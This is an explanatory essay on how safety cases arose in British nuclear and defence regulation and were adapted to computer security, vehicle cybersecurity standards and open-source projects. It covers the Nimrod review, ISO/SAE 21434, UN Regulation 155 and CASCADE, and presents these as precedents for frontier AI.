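# Safety cases in security, medical devices and self-driving vehicles, and what they show about frontier AI

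## What a safety case is and why its earlier moves matter

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The organisation that builds or runs the system normally writes the case, and a regulator or other reviewer reads it before a big decision, such as whether to switch the system on. The method grew out of British nuclear regulation and later spread to offshore oil, railways and defence. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have recently begun to adopt it.

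A safety case differs from other safety paperwork because it includes an argument. A test report contains results, and a certificate shows that someone followed a standard, but neither explains why those facts mean the system is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) describes a safety case as an argument about outcomes. It has to show that the system is safe enough, which takes more than showing that the design met a standard or that the team ran the best available tests. Reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the people presenting the case have to persuade them otherwise.

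### Claims, arguments and evidence

*The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), written by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation for its inspectors, explains the parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that can be true or false. Evidence is the facts offered to support it, such as calculations, test results or operating experience. The argument is the reasoning for why that evidence is enough to believe the claim.

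One of the guide's sample claims is that a reactor is safe to restart with its graphite in its current condition, and to run at normal power for a stated number of years. Most of the power reactors Britain has built have cores of graphite bricks, which radiation slowly damages, so operators really do face this decision. As it stands, though, nobody could check the claim. "Safe" and "current condition" are too loose, and the guide suggests making such terms precise in lower-level claims. An engineer might continue like this (the details are invented for illustration):

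- Claim: the control rods, which shut the reactor down, will still drop fully into the core at the end of the period, even during an earthquake.
- Argument: inspections show how far the bricks have cracked, a computer model forecasts how far they will crack, and the rods still drop in a test rig with worse damage than the forecast.
- Evidence: the inspection records, the checks of the model against past inspections, and the rig results.

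The sub-claims under a claim should together be equivalent to it. If the engineer covers the control rods but forgets fuel cooling, every sub-claim can be true while the reactor is unsafe. The regulator also expects important claims to rest on several kinds of evidence, so that an error in one, such as a computer model, does not invalidate the whole case.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) points out that most safety arguments are inductive, which means the evidence makes the claim probable but does not prove it. The notations that engineers use for these arguments go back to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. In the 1950s, he included "rebuttals", or circumstances in which the claim would fail, among the elements of an argument. In the reactor example, a rebuttal might be a kind of crack that the inspection equipment cannot detect.

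A large case has too many claims to follow in prose, so engineers often draw it as a diagram. They most commonly use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has the main claim at the top, sub-claims below it and references to the evidence at the bottom. Side notes record the context, such as which reactor the claim covers and what "safe" means there.

Hawkins also wants authors to separate two kinds of argument. The risk argument should contain only claims directly about the causal chain that leads to a hazard, such as the claim about the control rods. A separate confidence argument gives the reasons for relying on the evidence and the hazard analysis, such as the inspectors' competence or the equipment's accuracy. When authors mix the two, they tend to ramble, and readers struggle to find the part about risk.

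### Safe enough, and for how long

A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. Since no reactor has zero risk, a safety case needs an acceptance criterion, a stated test for whether the remaining risk is low enough.

The usual criterion in Britain is ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires an operator to keep reducing risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it gains. The duty comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects a safety case to list the options the operator considered, and the operator may reject an option only if it is less effective than the chosen one or its cost is grossly disproportionate. The regulator also has nine numerical targets, but its guide lists the belief that meeting them is enough as a common mistake. A plant with a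 very low accident probability can still fail the test if its operator passed over a cheap improvement.

A safety case is also meant to be through-life, meaning its owners begin it during design and keep it up to date until the system retires. At the design stage it is mostly a statement of intentions, and the detailed evidence comes later. British nuclear licences require an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and periodic review of existing cases. The graphite example shows why review is needed, since the argument that justified a reactor with new bricks gives little reason to think the same reactor is safe decades later.

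### Where the method came from

In 1957 one of the plutonium production piles at Windscale, in the north of England, caught fire and burned for several hours. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, the fire led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate. Accounts differ slightly on when safety cases began. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction to 1965, while *Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and Alexander, 2021) traces the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. *Safety Cases* places the conceptual basis of the method in the 1990s, when researchers at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard built on Toulmin's work. By then engineers had been writing safety cases for about thirty years with little theory to guide them.

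Another fire, the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster of July 1988, led to a public inquiry under Lord Cullen. The British authorities then committed to new regulations that would require offshore operators to prepare safety cases (Barrell, 1992). Military aircraft came under a similar requirement in September 2002.

All this suited a style of regulation in which the regulator sets a goal and makes the operator show how its plant meets it, rather than writing detailed rules for how to build the plant. TÜV UK (2022) attributes the British preference for goals to the variety of nuclear sites, which include reactors, fuel factories, waste stores and some military establishments. Writing detailed rules for all of them would have taken a very long time and a lot of money. Setting goals also fitted a principle that Risktec's *Regulatory reform* finds in the 1974 Act, that whoever creates a risk is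 best placed to manage it. And accidents showed that an operator could comply with every detailed rule without ever asking what might go wrong at its own plant.

*A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) describes the change across Europe as a shift of responsibility back to developers and operators. This would appeal to people in a new technical field, where nobody yet knows what the detailed rules should be. But judging an argument takes more skill than checking compliance with a rule, and the people who write the argument usually want a particular answer.

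### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had escaped, most likely during air-to-air refuelling, and reached a very hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, completed only the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of barrister Charles Haddon-Cave's independent inquiry, has become the standard account of how a safety case turns into a box-ticking exercise.

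BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the safety case, a project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. According to the review's executive summary, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot pipe. At handover meetings in 2004 the company nevertheless gave the impression that it had finished the work. The ministry's team signed off the reports without reading them carefully and later rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ's staff signed off without reading any of the reports.

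Haddon-Cave blamed much of this on a shared assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for thirty years. He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a competent one would have caught the fire risk and saved the aircraft. The evidence that the case was badly done is overwhelming. His claim about what a competent case would have achieved is less certain, but it is plausible, because the hazard was already on the list and someone only had to assess it.

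In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) added that the engineers and aircrew at the Nimrod's home base had taken no part in the work, and that very few of them knew the case existed. He found similar faults in military safety cases generally. They were too long and hard to read, trivial hazards got as much space as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked the process and ignored the substance. Consultants who had perhaps never seen the aircraft wrote many of the cases. He called the method invaluable and wanted to keep it, but with the armed services writing shorter cases themselves and renaming them "Risk Cases", so that authors would stop assuming the system was safe. Feakins and colleagues note that the ministry later considered risk cases and rejected them.

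Tim Kelly of the University of York anticipated most of this in January 2008, before the review appeared, in a short newsletter article called *Are Safety Cases Working?* It listed seven traps for authors. Haddon-Cave endorsed the article, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation reprints the traps for its inspectors. Several are ways of being less than honest. In an "apologetic" safety case, the authors explain away a known fault because a redesign would cost too much. In an "approximation to the truth", they state that they have dealt with every hazard but refer the reader to a log that shows a much messier picture. Others present a lot of routine detail without making an argument, or draw a diagram so large and colourful that it inspires confidence by itself. Kelly thought the biggest trap was treating the document as the goal, which easily produces "shelf-ware" that nobody opens again. He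 also warned that organisations often have people who can write a safety case but nobody with the skill to challenge it.

In 2025, Hawkins still found the standard of practice mixed. He named three recurring problems, which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson had also raised in criticizing the method. People writing safety cases look for evidence to support a conclusion they have already reached, start after the design is complete, or treat the safety case as paperwork. Starting late makes the other two problems worse, because once a system exists, the people who paid for it want to hear that it is safe, and finding that it is not has become very expensive.

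### The argument from precedent, and six questions to put to it

People who propose safety cases for frontier AI often appeal to this history. They argue that safety cases began in one dangerous industry and that other industries, and later computer security and self-driving vehicles, adapted them, so developers of frontier AI may adapt them too. Buhl and colleagues cite nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles as precedents, and Feakins and colleagues reconstruct the argument step by step.

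However, a field can adopt the name and the diagrams without having a regulator who can reject a safety case. Six questions help identify what each new field adopted and what it dropped. British nuclear practice is the baseline for most of them.

1. What do the authors claim? A nuclear case covers a defined operation, at a defined plant, for a defined period. The vaguer the claim, the less a reviewer can check.

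2. How do they find the hazards? The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects a thorough and systematic search, and it still receives cases whose authors overlooked fire, or treated an earthquake and a tsunami as unrelated events. An argument that covers every hazard on a list is no better than the list.

3. What counts as safe enough? British operators have ALARP, which rests on a statute. Engineers elsewhere may have to find a criterion of their own, and until they do, "acceptably safe" has no definite meaning.

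4. Who can reject the case? Independent assessment means review by people who did not write the case and can find it wanting. The Nimrod had an independent adviser on paper, and it made no difference, because nobody there read the reports.

5. How do the owners keep it current? Nuclear operators must revise their cases after modifications, incidents and periodic reviews. The burden grows with the pace of change, and software can change far more often than a reactor.

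6. What shows that the case made anything safer? Here even the older industries have no firm baseline. Habli and colleagues observe that proponents have justified safety cases with theory and with plausible, common-sense arguments. Buhl and colleagues, who favour the method, concede that there is little empirical evidence for it, although most practitioners consider it effective. In a reply to Leveson, Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, objects that critics give the Nimrod too much weight, and that published data from the North Sea do not bear out doubts about safety cases offshore. That is a fair complaint about arguing from one disaster. But after Piper Alpha the British authorities overhauled the organisation of offshore regulation as well as the law, so a better record in the North Sea would not show how much of the improvement came from the safety cases.

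## Security borrows the safety case, 2005 to 2017

In the early 2000s, computer security engineers began to ask whether they could write safety cases too. They would be arguing for security rather than safety, so they needed a broader term. An assurance case is the general form of a safety case, and its main claim can be about safety, security or another property, such as reliability. In a security assurance case, or security case, the main claim is that a system is adequately secure against attack.

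The idea spread through a series of workshops that began in Florence in June 2004, and through guidance that the US Department of Homeland Security paid to publish. Over the next dozen years, researchers tried the method on a few systems and worked out what changes when someone is trying to make the main claim false.

### Why security engineers wanted an argument

The guidance came from the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. *Arguing Security*, by Goodenough, Lipson and Weinstock (2007), explained how to write a security case in Goal Structuring Notation. They compared a security case to a legal case, in which a lawyer has to connect the evidence to the conclusion. They also wanted a security case to cover more than a typical product certificate does, including the people who run a system and the procedures they follow.

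Two of the three gave fuller reasons in a companion article, *Evidence of Assurance* (Weinstock and Lipson, 2013, first published in 2008). People often judged a product's security after its release by counting the vulnerabilities discovered or the break-ins its owners reported. Weinstock and Lipson argued that such counts could never give enough assurance for a critical system. Incident reports come after the damage, and a year without incidents may mean that the system is secure, that nobody attacked it, or that the owner kept no logs and failed to notice an attack. They thought penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in, was also inadequate by itself.

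Weinstock and Lipson's deeper complaint was that engineers had started to treat complicated software as a natural phenomenon they could only observe from outside, although people had built it and could have recorded how. They wanted evidence from the development process, such as design decisions, test plans and code reviews. Developers can rarely reconstruct such evidence afterwards, so the security case should begin with the design. They also quoted a US National Research Council report that called software "guilty until proven innocent", which puts the burden of proof where nuclear regulators put it.

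The objections to counting are sound, but it is hard to see how supporters of security cases could find out whether the method works without it. Goodenough and colleagues expected security cases to pay for themselves through fewer late repairs and fewer breaches, but admitted that the community still had to gather hard evidence for this. They also hoped that people would share reusable argument templates and record how secure the resulting systems turned out to be. Gathering that evidence and keeping those records would require counting incidents, though counts may be a poor reason to trust any one system.

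Buyers of secure products already had the Common Criteria, an international standard under which evaluators check a product against set security requirements and assign it a level of assurance. The Software Engineering Institute saw security cases as an addition to the standard, not a replacement. A developer could use a Common Criteria result as one piece of evidence in a security case, alongside evidence about operators, procedures and later changes to the product.

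### One security claim, worked down to its evidence

The main example in *Arguing Security* is about buffer overflows. A buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, and the excess spills into the memory next to it. An attacker who chooses the excess carefully can sometimes take control of the program. At the time, attackers had exploited this kind of flaw more than any other. The argument goes roughly like this:

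- Main claim: the system is acceptably secure. A side note refers to a document that defines "acceptably", for instance by ranking possible breaches by the loss they would cause.
- Sub-claims: there are no exploitable weaknesses in the requirements, the design, the code or the way people operate the system.
- A lower claim, under "code": the program has no buffer overflow vulnerabilities.
- Argument: the programmers knew how to avoid buffer overflows, and three different ways of searching for them turned up none that the developers left uncorrected.
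- Evidence: training records, the results of a review by experienced programmers, the output of a tool that scans code without running it, and the results of tests with invalid input. If the tool gave warnings, the file also explains why each was a false alarm.

The argument is weakest where it moves from "we searched and found nothing" to "there is nothing there". The strength of that step depends on how good the searches were, and Goodenough and colleagues accept that the claim could still be wrong. They note that scanning tools cannot detect some kinds of defect at all. In their template version, a developer may rely on only one of the three searches, though they recommend two or three where the consequences are worse. The case therefore depends heavily on the confidence argument about the reviewers, the tool and the tests.

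A safety engineer would often have a number to put here. Suppose a valve must close when pressure rises, and the safety case claims that it fails on no more than one demand in 1,000. If the true failure rate were one in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 successful tests in a row would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. So 3,000 tests without a failure, under realistic conditions, are good evidence for the claim.

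Suppose that one possible input in a billion causes a buffer overflow. Three thousand random tests would almost certainly miss it, and ordinary users might go for years without sending it. But an attacker who has found that input will send it every time, and it will work every time. The risk therefore depends on how likely someone is to look for the flaw, find it and use it. No laboratory test measures that likelihood, so the security case lists searches that found nothing instead of giving a failure rate like the valve's.

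### The early trials

Ankrum and Kromholz (2005) applied the method to three common standards in *Structured Assurance Cases*, and *Using argumentation to evaluate software assurance standards* applied it to the Common Criteria. Researchers in the second study wrote out the argument that the standard leaves implicit, which leads from "this product passed" to "this product is adequately secure". They then reviewed the argument critically and found 121 issues. Some were only vague wording. Others were more serious, because the standard did not ask for evidence that would have substantially raised confidence in the product. These gaps in the argument do not show that a product that passed is insecure, since it may be secure for reasons that nobody wrote down.

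Britain's Ministry of Defence had a more practical motive. Suppliers had to satisfy one set of officials that its avionics were safe and another that they were secure, and did much of the work twice. The ministry's procurement agency paid for a project called SafSec to cut the duplication. MERgE's *Recommendations for Security and Safety Co-engineering*, a review by a European research project, describes the resulting standard. The standard uses Goal Structuring Notation to break down its top goal, that "the system is demonstrably dependable", into 17 requirements. Developers put safety and security risks into one case and reuse the same evidence for both groups of officials, who keep their existing standards.

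Another reason to combine the two, besides cost, is that their requirements can conflict. A fire door, for example, should let anyone through for safety but stay locked for security. Separate cases could each be convincing and still require incompatible designs. A single case at least gives engineers a place to notice the conflict and explain how they resolved it.

*SafSec* (Lautieri, Cooper and Jackson, 2005) discusses what safety assurance and security assurance have in common. *Combining Security and Safety Principles in Practice* (Cockram and Lautieri, 2007) works through a detailed example, using aspects of the system's security to support its safety argument and safety techniques to support its security accreditation.

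CESG, the arm of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advised the British government on information security, then asked the University of York for a study. Rob Alexander, Richard Hawkins and Tim Kelly delivered their report in March 2011. CESG's slide presentation *Security Assurance Cases* (2011) describes the project's trial on a secure external keyboard and display for a mobile device called "Redberry". The researchers mapped the possible attacks, derived security requirements from them, and drew an assurance case to show how the design met the requirements.

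CESG's staff evaluated cryptographic products for government use, largely by reading the code by hand. When a vendor upgraded a product, a new evaluator had to work out why an earlier one had accepted it. CESG was interested in written arguments because they would preserve that reasoning. They might also help to train newcomers and to justify asking a vendor to redo something. CESG held a one-day workshop for evaluators, who generally liked the idea, and some planned to take a course in the drawing software. CESG then decided to "wait and see" whether the evaluators took it further.

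### How security differs from safety

Six years later, the York researchers Alexander, Hawkins and Kelly (2017) returned to the subject in *From Safety Cases to Security Cases*. They examined whether any of the differences between safety and security ruled out using the method in security. Critics of AI laboratories have since drawn on the paper, so the differences are worth considering one at a time.

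Most obviously, security has to deal with an intelligent adversary. CESG pointed out in its slides that a control valve that fails "does not actively encourage another to fail". If two valves each fail once in 100 demands, independently of each other, both will fail only once in 10,000. An attacker who has beaten one defence moves on to the next, perhaps using what he learned from the first, so the probabilities can no longer be multiplied. In the extreme case, he attacks in a way the defender hasn't prepared for. Weinstock and Lipson mention a colleague's name for this, the "Indiana Jones attack", after the film scene in which a master swordsman shows off his skill and the hero shoots him.

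The reply is that safety and security engineers still reason in much the same way. A safety engineer's fault tree works back from an accident to the failures that could combine to cause it, and a security engineer's attack tree works back from an attacker's goal to the steps that could achieve it. Both engineers derive requirements from the tree and argue that the system meets them. Safety engineers also have some experience of people who respond to the system, such as operators who bypass a safeguard because it slows them down.

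This reply shows that a security argument can have the same shape as a safety argument, but not that anyone can complete the attack tree. An operator who props open a guard does not want an accident and will probably stop if someone explains the danger, whereas an attacker is trying to cause harm and looks for the branch that the engineers left out. Goodenough and colleagues concluded that owners would have to revisit security cases more often than safety cases, because an adversary can invalidate an assumption even if nobody changes the system.

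Attack probabilities are also hard to estimate, as the buffer overflow example showed, but safety engineers have the same trouble with software. MERgE's review recounts an argument that the computer scientist John Rushby made in 1994 about systems whose required failure rates lie between one in ten million and one in a trillion per hour. At one failure per billion hours, a single machine would run for about 114,000 years, on average, between failures, which is far too long to test. Rushby pointed out that nearly all the assurance for such systems has to come from judgement, based on examining how people developed the software and analysing the software itself. If safety engineers accept that for aircraft, they cannot reasonably reject a security case because it gives no probability of attack.

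Weinstock and Lipson proposed using ALARP, as British nuclear operators do. ALARP does not require a probability for each attack, but the owner still has to estimate how much a further measure would help, which depends partly on how likely an attack is. They based that judgement on how bad a successful attack would be. This is workable, but unless someone is willing to say that an attack is unlikely, it could justify almost unlimited spending on a system whose failure would be catastrophic.

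Hardening is also difficult to fit into a safety case, where each protection normally addresses a hazard higher up in the diagram. Security engineers routinely add protections that address no particular threat, for instance by switching off every network service that a machine does not need. The author of a safety case can add an explicit claim about unforeseen attacks and list the hardening measures under it. The claim will be hard to support fully, but the measures will at least have a stated purpose. CESG noted that safety engineers harden less because added functions can make a failure more likely. A team that combines safety and security cases has to weigh that risk.

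Rapid patching makes it harder to keep the case current throughout a product's life. A nuclear operator plans a modification and revises the safety case for it, but a software company may want to release a fix the same week it learns of a vulnerability, and customers remain exposed during any review. *Arguing Security* recommends keeping the case under the same version control as the product, so that developers can see which claims a change affects and re-examine only those. When an attack succeeds, they should also find out which step in the reasoning failed.

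That is good advice, and a well-organised case would make a change easier to assess than a pile of test reports would. But following the advice takes people who know the argument well enough to update it quickly for every change. A trial on a keyboard cannot show whether a company could do that for years on a large product.

Alexander and colleagues also had to consider that security engineers often worked with weaker development processes. CESG reported a common belief that accidents usually come from bad requirements or design, while most security holes come from mistakes in the code. It suggested this might only mean that security developers were less disciplined, in which case the difference reflected the state of the industry at the time and could disappear.

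A vendor that kept no design records and held no code reviews has little evidence to cite, and poor processes can make an assurance case difficult to write. In Weinstock and Lipson's view, reviewers may reasonably consider a development process inadequate for a high-assurance system if it does not produce the evidence reviewers need.

### The trouble with being frank

The remaining difference is the hardest to deal with, because it concerns who may read the case. A safety engineer can admit that a pipe is weak without making it weaker. A good security case, however, would be well worth stealing, because an attacker could learn from it what the developers assumed he could not do, which warnings they had dismissed as false alarms, and where their evidence was thin.

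This danger gives authors a respectable reason to be vague. Kelly had warned about safety cases that smooth over an untidy hazard log, and a security team could do the same and justify it as caution. It is better to write the full case and restrict who sees it. Evaluators of secure products already examine designs and source code in confidence, and Alexander and colleagues thought that writing a security case appeared compatible with typical evaluation processes. CESG was also cautious about its own project. York had not put the work on its website, and CESG's presenter planned to ask the agency's release manager whether it could be made public.

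Confidentiality protects the system, but it reduces the number of people who can find a mistake in the argument. Few people read the Nimrod's safety case, and the independent adviser was not one of them. A developer could publish the claims and an outline of the argument while keeping the evidence private, but outsiders would then be unable to check the evidence, which is the most important part. Secrecy makes it especially important that the few permitted readers are competent, have enough time and do not work for the author.

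### What had come of it by 2017

The York report of 2011 said the differences in applying assurance cases to security were likely to be "incidental rather than fundamental". The 2017 paper reached much the same conclusion, that they "do not appear to be insurmountable". The arguments support this limited conclusion. None of the differences makes a security case impossible, and safety engineers had already faced milder forms of several of them. But Kelly and Hawkins were leading advocates of safety cases, and they were judging mostly from reasoning and small experiments. Their conclusion that the obstacles could be overcome is also a good deal weaker than a claim that someone had overcome them.

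Practice changed very little in the six years between the two papers. In 2011 CESG found no widespread use of security cases, only small case studies and promising experiments. In 2017 Alexander and colleagues again reported that security engineers had not widely used assurance cases, though they mentioned guidance and promising experiments. There was still no public account of a major application. Secret applications may have existed, since military and intelligence agencies had paid for much of the work, but nobody outside could learn from them.

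One likely reason is that few people could insist on a security case. CESG could advise, and vendors valued its approval because it helped them sell abroad, but it had no legal power over them. An evaluator who wanted a security case had to persuade the vendor to write one, whereas a British nuclear operator needs an adequate safety case to comply with its licence. Carmakers and some open-source developers took the method further from 2018.

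## Security cases in car standards and open-source software, 2018 to 2026

Carmakers were familiar with the method before they took up security cases, as many had written safety cases since 2011, when the standard ISO 26262 set rules for preventing harm from malfunctioning vehicle electronics. By 2018 cars also had external connections, and a joint committee of ISO and SAE International, an engineering association, was drafting a companion standard on deliberate attacks. The two bodies published it in August 2021 as ISO/SAE 21434, which requires a cybersecurity case, the car industry's name for a security assurance case.

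### The cybersecurity case in ISO/SAE 21434

The standard covers the electronic systems of road vehicles from the first concept to decommissioning. BSI's *Road vehicles cybersecurity engineering* notes that the standard does not prescribe any particular technology. Engineers carry out a set of activities and record the results in documents called work products. One of these is the cybersecurity case, listed as WP-06-02 in a workbook of templates from the security company Yarix (2025). The case must contain the argument that a system or component is secure, and cites other work products in support, such as the threat analysis and the test reports.

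People writing these cases get little further help with the argument itself. In *Towards an ISO/SAE 21434 vehicle cybersecurity case*, published two years after the standard, Ruddle, Devaraj and Wooderson (2023) were still considering what a case for a whole vehicle should contain, and they called their outline preliminary.

The manufacturer also decides whether anyone assesses the case, and may skip the assessment if it can justify doing so on grounds of risk. Otherwise it appoints an assessor, who recommends acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection. The assessor must be independent but may work for the same company.

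The British engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA (2026) describes an example from a draft companion document, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, of how to decide an assessor's degree of independence. Products at the lowest "cybersecurity assurance level" need no assessment. At the next level, the assessor must not have the same direct manager as the people who wrote the documents. Above that, the assessor must be independent of the writers' department in management, resources and the authority to release the product. ISO 26262 uses similar grades for safety assessments.

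Even the strictest of these grades allows a colleague to assess the case. An outside assessor may also read a case carelessly, as happened with the Nimrod, but a colleague has an additional reason to be lenient if the case could delay the company's next model.

### What the law requires

The legal force comes from a different document, *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), written by UNECE, the United Nations body that sets international vehicle rules. In countries that apply the regulation, a manufacturer needs approval under it before selling a type of vehicle. According to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*, the regulation has covered all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024 and new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026.

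Approval has two stages. The authority first examines how the manufacturer manages security during development, during production and afterwards, and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. It then examines the vehicle type. The manufacturer must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, put proportionate protections in place and test them. An annex lists threats the manufacturer must consider, including hijacked software updates, forged messages from other vehicles and infected USB sticks. The authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the protections on a real vehicle, alone or with the manufacturer. It must refuse approval if the risk assessment, the protections or the tests fall short.

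None of this requires manufacturers to have a cybersecurity case. Regulation 155 mentions ISO/SAE 21434 only in a footnote, as an example of what an authority's staff should know. Manufacturers widely use the standard to comply with the regulation, so many should have a case to show, but the regulation does not list the lack of one as a ground for refusing approval.

An engineer could draw most of a security case from the required documents, in which the manufacturer has to describe the risks, the protections, how each protection addresses the risks, and the test results. The documents would lack an overall claim and an explanation of why the list of risks is complete and why the tests are enough. Those are the hardest parts of the argument to write, and a reviewer looking for mistakes would probably start there.

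In other respects Regulation 155 goes well beyond what earlier supporters of security cases could achieve, because a vehicle approval authority can keep a car off the market. The manufacturer must monitor for attacks until the last vehicle of the type is off the road. It must also report at least once a year on whether its protections still work, and it can lose its certificate if the report or its response is inadequate.

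The rules also deal sensibly with the risk that a frank document will help attackers. The manufacturer gives the authority a formal file to keep but can hold more detailed material on its own premises for inspection, and the public sees neither. Authorities must explain their methods to each other by uploading them to a shared database at least 14 days before first granting an approval under them, and other countries' authorities may comment.

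### What two carmakers wanted from a case

In *Security Assurance Cases for Road Vehicles*, Mohamad, Åström and colleagues (2020) studied a car manufacturer and a truck manufacturer in Sweden while the ISO/SAE 21434 standard was still a draft. They first reviewed 13 laws, standards and guidelines from Europe, the United States and China. Only two explicitly mentioned a security case: the ISO/SAE 21434 draft and an earlier SAE guideline. The researchers thought a case would help with the other 11, but that is a weaker reason to write one than an explicit mention.

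Staff at the truck company then proposed 13 uses for a security case, and ten security experts ranked them. Proving compliance to the authorities ranked first, assessing a product's security second, and defending the company in court third.

A functional safety assessor told the researchers that a security case could serve as an "umbrella document" that leads an assessor to the right analyses. A case that did only this would be a convenient index. A company motivated mainly by compliance could be satisfied with that and never ask whether the analyses together show that the vehicle is secure.

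The company's senior lawyer said a structured, evidence-based argument would "definitely be used as evidence in court". The other side would search it for gaps. The lawyer advised writing the argument during development, because a company that waited until it was sued would have to explain the delay and might no longer be able to find the evidence. Fear of a lawsuit could make authors more thorough, but it could also discourage them from recording doubts.

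### CASCADE

The same research group, again with a co-author from the truck maker AB Volvo, went on to design a method for building these cases. Mohamad (2023), in *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains*, describes the result, CASCADE. It organises the argument around assets, meaning the parts of the system that are worth protecting. The researchers used a headlamp system, an example that appears in ISO/SAE 21434, to show how it works. A simplified version might run like this (some details are invented for illustration):

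- Main claim: the headlamp system is acceptably secure, by the company's own definition.
- Assets: the signal that switches the lamps on and off is an asset, and nobody can forge or alter it. CASCADE's "white-hat" block contains claims of this kind.
- Attacks: nobody can turn the lamps off at night by breaking into another unit in the car and sending a false signal from there. Claims that rule out particular attacks go in the "black-hat" block.
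- Treatment of risk: the company has reduced the remaining risk by making the lamp unit check who sent each message.
- Evidence: the design documents, and the results of tests in which engineers sent false messages.

CASCADE also includes claims about the quality of the case itself. Each level has a completeness claim that the case covers everything relevant, for example that the list of assets is complete. Each citation of evidence comes with a confidence claim that the evidence is good enough. These claims serve the same purpose as a separate confidence argument, but they appear next to the steps they concern, so a reviewer can see which step is weak.

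Completeness claims need their own evidence. A team can check its list of signals against a wiring diagram, but it cannot check a list of attacks that way, nor can it be sure that an attack tree is complete. Stating the claim at least makes the assumption explicit, though there may be little to support it beyond the competence of the people who made the list.

The method saves effort through a "generic sub-case" of arguments that apply to all of a company's products, such as those about its security policy. Large manufacturers could hardly manage without something like it, but an error in a shared argument affects every product that relies on it.

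The evaluation was small. While developing CASCADE, the researchers met several times with a cybersecurity expert from Volvo Trucks, who suggested improvements. They then presented the finished method and the headlamp example to the expert, who compared them with the company's working practices and found that they fitted well. Two researchers also matched the requirements of ISO/SAE 21434 to the parts of a CASCADE case, agreeing on 71% before they discussed the rest. This is decent evidence that a truck maker could fit CASCADE into its existing work. But the expert had helped to shape the method, and the researchers did not use it to look for security flaws in a real vehicle that the company would otherwise have missed.

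### The research behind the method

Mohamad, Steghöfer and Scandariato (2021) reviewed the academic literature in *Security Assurance Cases – State of the Art of an Emerging Approach*. They searched three databases in January 2019, got 8,440 results, and ended up with 51 relevant papers. Of these, 36 tested their proposals, mostly with illustrative examples; only 11 used case studies. In 31 of the 36, the authors judged their own work. In the other five, outsiders did, including industrial partners, security experts and a regulator.

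The review found 26 ways of building a security case, and most of the attention went to the argument. Four dealt only with evidence. Of the 16 that covered both argument and evidence, five gave no example of the evidence. A company could learn from this literature how to lay out the argument without learning what evidence should support it.

Researchers had used 16 software tools, many of them designed for safety cases. None could automatically update the evidence in a case with data from, for example, an intrusion detection system. Ten papers dealt with reusable argument templates, which came from standards, textbook properties and, in one study, past security incidents. None of the templates came from a case that a company had used, so the literature did not yet show the sharing among practitioners that Goodenough and colleagues had hoped for.

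The review concluded that companies would have to "learn, experiment and develop a lot internally", at high cost, and called for proper guidance. It found no papers that opposed security cases or reported a failed trial, which it saw as a possible sign of publication bias, since researchers tend to publish successes.

Later studies involved companies more closely. Mohamad's thesis includes a trial of CASCADE at a large medical device manufacturer. The researchers found 17 uses for a security case at the company, but recommended that it create a new role and change its design reviews and release rules to keep the case up to date. They also held seven focus groups with staff from six organisations in three industries. Individual teams kept their own security records, often without thinking of them as evidence, and the organisations had no company-wide system to manage them. Most of the difficulties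 were organisational, such as finding people with the right skills.

Software could help with some of this work. The group trained a program to pick out security requirements from long documents and tested it on Regulation 155, where it found 77% of them. That might save an engineer some time on a first reading, but someone still has to read the whole text, because a case that left out the other 23% would have serious gaps.

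### The silver badge

Open-source developers, who publish their code for anyone to use and change, have a very different model. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group within the Linux Foundation, runs a scheme of "best practices" badges at three levels: passing, silver and gold. Projects certify themselves, free of charge, by filling in a public web form. For the silver badge, a project must supply an assurance case that justifies why it meets its security requirements. The case has to include four things:

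- a threat model, which describes who might attack and how
- the trust boundaries, which are the places where data or commands pass from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one
- an argument that the developers applied the principles of secure design
- an argument that they countered common weaknesses in code.

This is much more specific than the instruction in ISO/SAE 21434, and a volunteer with no training in safety cases could follow it.

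In *A Sample Security Assurance Case Pattern* (2018), David A. Wheeler, who led the development of the badge scheme, presents a worked example of a security case for the web application that awards the badges. The main claim is that the application is adequately secure against moderate threats, so the developers do not have to show, for instance, that it could withstand a determined intelligence agency.

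Wheeler divides the security requirements into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Most of the data on the site is public, so confidentiality mainly concerns passwords and email addresses. Integrity means that only authorised people can edit a project's entry. Wheeler is open about the remaining risk to availability, as a safety engineer would be. An attacker with enough resources could overwhelm the site, though Wheeler argues that the operators could get it working again.

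The argument about design goes through established principles, such as giving each part of a program only the access it needs, and the argument about code goes through a published list of common web vulnerabilities. One of these is SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the program runs them. According to the case, the application's software framework normally keeps such input separate from commands. The approach resembles the buffer overflow example in *Arguing Security*, except that the developers also try to make the mistake hard to commit.

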